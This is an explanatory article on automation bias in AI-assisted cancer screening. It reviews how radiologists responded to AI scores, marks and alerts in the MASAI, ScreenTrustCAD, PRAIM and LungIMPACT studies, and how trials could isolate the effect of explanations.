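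Another option is never to show the radiologist the AI's output. Brancato, Magni and Saieva compared AI that supports a radiologist during the reading with AI that acts as a separate second reader and flags any case with a cancer probability of at least 10%. A radiologist who doesn't see the AI's output can't defer to it, but she also loses its help. In the same study, seeing the output while reading raised average sensitivity from 69.2% to 84.5%.

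It also made the radiologists perform more alike. The standard deviation of their sensitivities, a measure of how far they spread around the average, fell from 15.6 to 8.1 points. This is mostly good, because weaker readers improved. But if everyone follows the same marks, two radiologists may start to miss the same cancers.

### Arguments for both diagnoses

Software could show the best evidence for and against cancer, instead of only the evidence that supports its answer. For a flagged mass, it might report that the border looks irregular, which suggests cancer, and that the mass has not changed since 2022, which suggests that it is benign. If the flag were false, the radiologist would then see a reason to doubt it on the same screen.

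The idea is attractive, but Conti notes that direct evidence on cognitive bias in breast imaging with AI is limited and that many of the expected effects are still theoretical. Discouragingly, radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues described earlier were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when a language model listed several possible diagnoses. A list is not the same as an argument for and against, but the result shows that offering alternatives doesn't automatically make people more critical.

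Text that argues both sides could also make a clear case look uncertain. If a mass is obviously malignant, a paragraph on why it might be benign only adds reading time and doubt. A language model that can describe a "pearly or waxy" lesion in a picture that contains no lesion could also invent evidence for either side.

### Deliberate friction

Some designers want to slow clinicians down when they might follow the AI without thinking. For example, the software could hide its output until the radiologist asks for it, or require a written reason before she changes her opinion.

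For a radiologist who reads 5,000 screening examinations a year, an extra ten seconds on each would add about 14 hours a year. If the delay applied only when she changed her mind after seeing the AI, and she did so as often as the residents did, it would add less than an hour and a half.

The Nottingham results suggest an even narrower target, the dangerous case in which a radiologist finds something suspicious, sees no AI mark, and decides that the breast is normal. If she has already recorded her first opinion, the software can detect the change and ask her to explain it. A pause triggered only by AI flags would not help with cancers the AI fails to mark.

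Researchers would need to test this on radiologists during a full working day, when people may start closing pop-ups unread.

### Training on known failures

General warnings about AI seem to have little effect. In the second part of the pilot experiment on mammograms, radiologists watched a video about AI's strengths, its limitations, or both, or watched no video. According to Veterinary View Box, they followed the AI's suggestions regardless of which group they were in.

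This is not surprising, since knowing that AI makes mistakes doesn't help a radiologist recognise one. Pesapane argues in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that radiologists need to understand a model's calibration, how it fails in the local population, and how it affects their own perception. The Milan study likewise recommends teaching from cases in which radiologists and the AI disagreed.

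Some material for training clinicians to catch AI errors already exists. Martiniussen and colleagues found that the AI's marks were mostly on calcifications alone in false alarms, but far less often in cancers. A radiologist who knows this can consider whether the AI has raised a false alarm when it marks only a few specks of calcium. A hospital could also add cancers its tool has missed to practice sessions, so that staff see an unmarked cancer there before they encounter one at work. An experiment would need to test whether the lesson lasts for months.

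Dratsch suggests two other approaches in an article from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA): showing the probability of each output, and making sure clinicians feel accountable for their decisions. Accountability could lead clinicians to accept more false alarms, because those who fear a lawsuit have a reason to accept the AI's flags.

### Warnings about a particular image

A tool could also warn staff when its own result is less reliable than usual. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, December 2026) reports on a system, presented at RSNA's annual conference, that rates how far to trust the AI on each mammogram. The system had a sensitivity of 93% and a negative predictive value of 94.6%, meaning that 94.6% of the women it classed as negative did not have cancer.

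That leaves about one woman in 19 with a cancer, compared with one in 800 among the unflagged women in the earlier illustration. The test must have included far more cancers than ordinary screening does, because otherwise the system would be useless for screening. Neither figure shows whether radiologists who saw the ratings caught more of the AI's errors.

Showing radiologists an unmarked mammogram with a warning that the AI is unreliable on that image deserves a proper trial, because it could help with cancers where other explanations can't. The radiologist would know to rely on her own reading. The warning would have to be fairly rare to keep her attention, and it would fail whenever the AI was confidently wrong.

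Hospitals can also reduce the number of errors staff have to catch. In an editorial on the Nottingham study, quoted in Hall's July article, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna recommends repeating local validation regularly, because even experienced radiologists may not notice when an update makes a good tool worse.

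## Screening trials and hospitals where the tools are in use

In experiments with test images, readers know that no patient depends on their answers, and the image sets usually contain far more cancers than a clinic sees. Four large studies have followed cancer-detection AI in ordinary care. MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD took place in Swedish breast screening, PRAIM in German breast screening, and LungIMPACT in English hospitals that take chest X-rays for GPs.

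Staff in all four worked with little more than a score or label and a mark on the image.

| Study | What staff saw | When they saw it |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | A score from 1 to 10 for each mammogram, plus marks on suspicious areas if the score was 8 or higher | The score from the start, the marks after a first look |
| ScreenTrustCAD | A score for the examination, plus an outline and a score for each suspicious area | Only at the consensus discussion |
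| PRAIM | A "normal" tag, or an alert with the suspicious area marked | The tag before reading, the alert only after the radiologist had called the mammogram normal |
| LungIMPACT | Marks on the X-ray and the names of findings, such as "nodule" | While writing the report |

### MASAI: a score and a few marks

The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, Transpara software scored each mammogram. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

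Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, describe the display and the results for the first 80,000 women. Radiologists saw the score in their worklist and again beside the image. They first read the mammogram without marks. If the score was 8 or higher, they then looked at the software's marks on calcifications and soft-tissue lesions, each with its own score. About three quarters of the mammograms scored 7 or lower and had no marks, so for most women the radiologist saw only a number, with no indication of what had produced it.

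In the MASAI trial, radiologists found one cancer for every 14 mammograms with an AI score of 10, one for every 212 with a score of 8 or 9, and about one for every 5,000 with a score of 7 or lower. Lång and colleagues wanted this knowledge to influence the radiologists, and expected it to make them more willing to recall women with high scores and less willing to recall women with low ones. They describe the design as taking advantage of the bias that AI introduces. MASAI therefore used the score's influence on radiologists, which most proposals for reducing over-reliance try to weaken.

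The radiologists often overruled the software. Under the trial's protocol, they were to recall the 1% of women with the highest scores unless the flag was an obvious false positive. They dismissed 301 of these 490 flags (61%) and recalled the other 189 women, 136 of whom had cancer. The safety analysis came too early to show whether any of the 301 women had a cancer that the radiologists missed.

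Gommers and colleagues published the final results in January 2026, reporting 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in return for less reading work. Radiologists did 44% less reading with AI. The observed 12% reduction in interval cancers could be chance. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 35% fewer to 18% more, which is just within the 20% limit.

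Sensitivity rose from 73.8% without AI to 80.5% with it. The trial calculated sensitivity by dividing the cancers found at screening by those cancers plus the interval cancers, which appear between screens. Finding more cancers at screening therefore raises sensitivity even if the number of interval cancers doesn't fall. The published figures imply about 338 / (338 + 82) with AI and 262 / (262 + 93) without. AI-supported screening found about 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared between screens. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may save some lives, but some may be slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm.

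MASAI is strong evidence that a screening programme can work well and safely when radiologists know little about why the software flagged a mammogram. But the trial can't show whether a written reason would have helped the radiologists recognise some of the 82 cancers they missed, or would have persuaded them to recall more healthy women. Every radiologist in the AI group had the same display, and the comparison group had no AI.

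The result may also depend on the radiologists and their equipment. Fifteen of the 16 radiologists had more than two years' experience in breast imaging, and only those 15 could read mammograms alone. They all worked at one centre, with one type of mammography machine. Lund University says many Swedish regions have started to introduce AI-supported screening, and some of them will have less experienced radiologists or different machines.

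Other trials have also found higher cancer detection with AI support. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes AI-STREAM, a study in South Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram. Radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support, compared with 5.01 without it, and the recall rate did not change significantly. The review advises against averaging the results of such trials because they were designed to answer different questions.

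### ScreenTrustCAD: flags from software and from colleagues

In ScreenTrustCAD, Lunit's mammography software served as a third reader at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result or each other's opinion. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, it went to a consensus discussion. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) say in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* that the radiologists at this discussion had all the AI information for every case.

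One radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists, and led to 4% fewer recalls. This pairing also flagged 21% more mammograms than two radiologists did, so the drop in recalls depended on the discussion of which flagged patients to recall.

In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues later used data from 54,991 women to examine how the discussion treated flags from different readers.

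| Who flagged the mammogram | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| One radiologist alone | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25.0%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

Women flagged by a radiologist were three times as likely to be recalled after discussion as women flagged only by the AI. But among the women recalled, those flagged only by the AI were more than six times as likely to have cancer. When two radiologists flagged a woman and the AI didn't (third row), 360 women were recalled after discussion, and nine cancers were found.

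The radiologists may have trusted their colleagues too much and the AI too little. Dembrower and colleagues suggest that knowing two radiologists had seen nothing suspicious made those in the discussion more likely to dismiss the AI's flag. If so, some of the 1,800 women whose AI-only flags they dismissed had cancers that a recall would have found.

Radiologists using sound judgment could also have produced the same numbers. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* quotes the researchers' caution that the mammograms flagged by AI may have contained signs that are less obvious to a radiologist. In the discussion, radiologists may have recalled patients only for the few AI flags that seemed convincing on a second look, and those would naturally include many cancers.

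### Why the recall figures cannot settle it

The 22% figure describes the women who were recalled after discussion. Judging whether those decisions were too strict would require knowing the chance of cancer among the women who were discussed but not recalled.

The radiologists could have produced the recalls in the table without any prejudice against the AI, by recalling every woman with at least a 2% chance of cancer. Among the women flagged only by the AI, 86 had a 22% chance, and among those flagged by one radiologist, 263 had a 3.4% chance. If the other 1,800 and 1,595 women in these groups had a 0.1% chance, the 2% rule would give exactly the recalls in the table. But if the 1,800 women had a 3% chance, the radiologists dismissed about 54 cancers in their discussion, while recalling women with a similar risk because a colleague had flagged them.

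A figure as high as 54 is unlikely. At the rate in MASAI's comparison group, about 97 of the women in ScreenTrustCAD would have had an interval cancer, so 54 would be more than half of them. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which Transpara gave 45% of interval cancers its top score, which it gives to about a tenth of all mammograms. Lunit's software flagged only 5.7% of mammograms in Stockholm. A smaller number, perhaps 10 or 20, is quite possible.

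Follow-up could show how many of the dismissed flags marked real cancers. Dembrower and colleagues planned to follow the women for 23 months and look for interval cancers after dismissed flags. Follow-up would have ended in about May 2024 for the last women, but they do not appear to have published the results by early December 2026. The analysis would have to check that each cancer grew where the AI had drawn its outline, as all the AI-only cancers found at screening had. A later cancer in the other breast would not show that the radiologists had been wrong to dismiss the flag.

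If the follow-up does reveal many missed cancers, better explanations might help. The radiologists already saw where the AI had found something and how suspicious it was. Telling them that 22% of patients recalled after only the AI flagged them had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by only one radiologist, might change their decisions as much as better explanations would.

### PRAIM: alerts after a normal reading

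German radiologists accepted AI flags far more often in PRAIM, which covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* that the software, made by the company Vara, tagged 57% of mammograms as normal before anyone read them. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it had a "safety net" that raised an alert and marked the suspicious area if a radiologist called the mammogram normal. The radiologist then had to accept or reject the suggestion.

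| Stage | Number | Share of alerts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that radiologists saw | 2,233 | 100% |
| Alerts they accepted | 1,077 | 48% |
| Women recalled after an accepted alert | 541 | 24% |
| Cancers found in those women | 204 | 9% |

Radiologists changed their minds on almost half of the alerts, and the consensus conference recalled half of those women, 38% of whom had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say that screening would have missed these 204 cancers without the alerts. That may be a slight overestimate, because two radiologists read each woman's images and the other one might have caught some of the cancers.

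The German and Swedish rates measure different things, so the tenfold gap between them doesn't show that German radiologists trust AI ten times as much. Accepting an alert in PRAIM meant reconsidering a normal reading, whereas the 4.6% in Stockholm is a recall rate, for which the comparable German figure is 24%. Lunit's software in Stockholm also flagged nearly four times as large a share of mammograms as Vara's safety net did in PRAIM. About 9% of PRAIM alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 1% (19 of 1,886) of AI-only flags in Stockholm, so radiologists had good reason to take the PRAIM alerts more seriously.

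The alert came after the radiologist had formed an opinion, as many proposals for reducing automation bias recommend. Radiologists also seem to have thought about the alerts. The median reading time was 99 seconds for examinations in the safety net, 30 seconds for those with no AI label, and 16 seconds for those tagged normal.

Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were on real cancers. Eisemann and colleagues left this to a follow-up of two to three years. ScreenTrustCAD has the same gap, and it matters just as much for judging the display, because without this number a 48% acceptance rate could be too low or too high.

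The "normal" tag deserves as much attention as the alert, because a radiologist who trusts it may miss a cancer and never learn of it. Radiologists using the AI found 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms that it had tagged as normal. Radiologists in the comparison group, who didn't see the tags, found 25 among 107,164 such mammograms. At that rate, the radiologists using the AI would have found about 36.

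The shortfall is at the edge of what chance could produce, and it may have another cause. PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI viewer, and some used it for the mammograms tagged normal and switched to their usual viewer for the rest. The AI viewer initially could not enlarge all four images at once, so radiologists who noticed something odd on a mammogram tagged normal may have switched to their usual viewer to examine it. That would have put any cancer they found in the comparison group.

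The same habit complicates the main result. After adjusting for it, Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, with a similar recall rate. The adjustment is careful, and other methods gave nearly the same estimate. Still, it depends on having measured everything that influenced the radiologists' choice of viewer. MASAI didn't need that assumption because it assigned women to groups at random.

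### LungIMPACT: a faster report but no faster diagnosis

In LungIMPACT, the trial of X-ray triage described earlier, five English NHS trusts ran software called qXR on 93,326 chest X-rays and reordered the reporting queue on randomly chosen days. Woznitza and colleagues found that the median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34 with reordering. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with the reordered queue and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The median wait for a CT scan was 53 days either way.

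On every day of the LungIMPACT trial, the reporting radiologists and radiographers had the AI's marks and named findings, however the queue was ordered. The trial therefore compared two ways of ordering the work, not AI with no AI or more explanation with less.

UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer* shows a limit on what any explanation could achieve. In it, Woznitza says that the bottleneck is "everything that happens next", such as the CT appointment and the clinic slot. Only 172 patients had a CT scan on the day of their X-ray. Even if a radiologist understood perfectly why the software had flagged an X-ray, the patient would still have had to wait for a scanner. In an earlier, smaller study by some of the same researchers, radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients straight for a scan, and the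 median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32.

The trial's most worrying result concerns the 558 patients who turned out to have lung cancer.

| AI result | Radiology report | Patients with cancer | Median days to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 |
| Abnormal | Normal | 53 | 106 |
| Normal | Abnormal | 22 | 50 |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 |

The AI flagged an abnormality on the X-rays of 53 patients whose reports noted none. These patients waited more than two months longer for a diagnosis than patients whose X-rays were abnormal according to both the AI and the report. "Abnormal" means any of the 29 findings that the software looks for, including an enlarged heart. Some of the flags may therefore have had nothing to do with the cancer, so the result doesn't show that the AI found 53 cancers that staff ignored.

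The reporters may also have had good reasons for dismissing what they saw. Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few cases in which a reporter definitely made an error, and they have not finished analysing them. The trial also does not record whether a reporter studied a mark and rejected it or never looked at it. An explanation might help a reporter who studied the mark, but not one who never looked at it.

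Reporters dismissed many of the AI's flags. Experts reviewed 26,505 X-rays on which the AI and the report disagreed about at least one finding. They judged 5,783 of the AI's 7,089 nodule flags on these X-rays to be false, or 82%. The share over all X-rays would be lower, because the experts reviewed only those with a disagreement. Staff said they could dismiss most false alarms quickly. That saves time, but a reporter who dismisses four nodule flags out of five may well give the fifth too little attention.

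Most disagreements were harmless. The trial's abstract reports actionable findings in 6,750 cases, or 23.9%, but that number seems to include 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed. The recommendations listed in the paper add up to 4,994, or 19% of the X-rays that the experts reviewed. Of these recommendations, 3,077 were for a GP to follow up incidental findings.

### Daily use

Trial results seldom show why staff made their decisions. Stavropoulou and colleagues interviewed staff at the LungIMPACT hospitals and heard about pressure in the opposite direction from the 53 cases. Radiographers tended to go along with the AI when it flagged an abnormality, even if they suspected a false alarm, because they would be answerable for a missed cancer. The mock-jury experiments would predict this behaviour. Both patterns can exist in the same department, since a radiographer may dismiss dozens of doubtful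 marks on enlarged hearts but hesitate to overrule the AI on a possible tumour.

One radiologist at these hospitals complained that the tool was "just saying there's a blob there". The radiologist objected more to the missing context than to the tool's hidden reasoning. Staff interpret an X-ray together with the patient's age, symptoms and earlier images, but the tool analysed only the current image. A heatmap would have highlighted the blob without adding this context.

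*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a survey of 65 radiologists who used software to look for bleeding in the brain, not cancer. Half of them trusted it when it matched their own reading, but only two did when it conflicted with their first impression. Just 18.5% thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable. A tool can improve a diagnosis only by disagreeing with the radiologist, so these answers suggest it would seldom help unless radiologists looked again despite their distrust, and a survey can't show whether they did.

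*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) is a field study of how radiologists in three departments of a major US hospital used AI tools for assessing breast cancer, lung cancer and bone age. In all three departments, the AI's results often differed from the radiologists' first judgment and came without reasons, which made the radiologists less certain. Only one department's radiologists regularly took the results into account, and they had developed ways of questioning a result and relating it to their own reasoning. Radiologists in the other two departments left the AI's results out of their final decisions.

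The lack of reasons was therefore an obstacle, but it was not the only thing that determined the outcome, since one department found a way to work with equally opaque results. That department's methods took effort, and a radiologist who reads a mammogram in 16 seconds has no time for them. The PRAIM alerts may have succeeded partly because they required this effort on fewer than one mammogram in 100. However, the three US departments also differed in their tools and tasks, so the study can't show that questioning the AI improved the diagnoses.

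### What it would take to isolate an explanation's effect

None of these studies randomised who received an explanation. MASAI and PRAIM compared no AI with a whole package, including the score, the marks and a new workflow. ScreenTrustCAD used one display for all consensus discussions, and LungIMPACT used one for all reporters.

Comparisons within a trial don't isolate the effect of the AI's marks on radiologists. In MASAI, mammograms with scores of 8 to 10 had marks and those with lower scores had none, but the marked group also contained nearly all the cancers. Any difference in how radiologists handled the two groups could come from the patients rather than the marks.

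A trial designed for the purpose could give all radiologists the same AI and add a written reason for half of them. Its size would depend on the outcome it measured. Suppose the researchers hoped that the reasons would cut interval cancers by a tenth, from 1.55 to about 1.40 per 1,000 women. For an 80% chance of detecting this, a standard formula gives the number of women needed in each group:

n = 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

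Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of interval cancer. The trial would need about 960,000 women in each group, for a total 18 times that of MASAI. Screening programmes are unlikely to run a trial that large just to test a line of text.

Testing the explanation on alerts would require a much smaller study. Radiologists in PRAIM saw 2,233 alerts, 9% of which led to a cancer diagnosis. If the software had randomly added a reason to half of these alerts, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 9% to about 13%. Detecting an improvement smaller than this large one would take more alerts, but a national programme could collect them within a few years. The researchers would also have to follow the women whose alerts the radiologists rejected, because radiologists would also find more cancers if the reasons led them to accept every alert.
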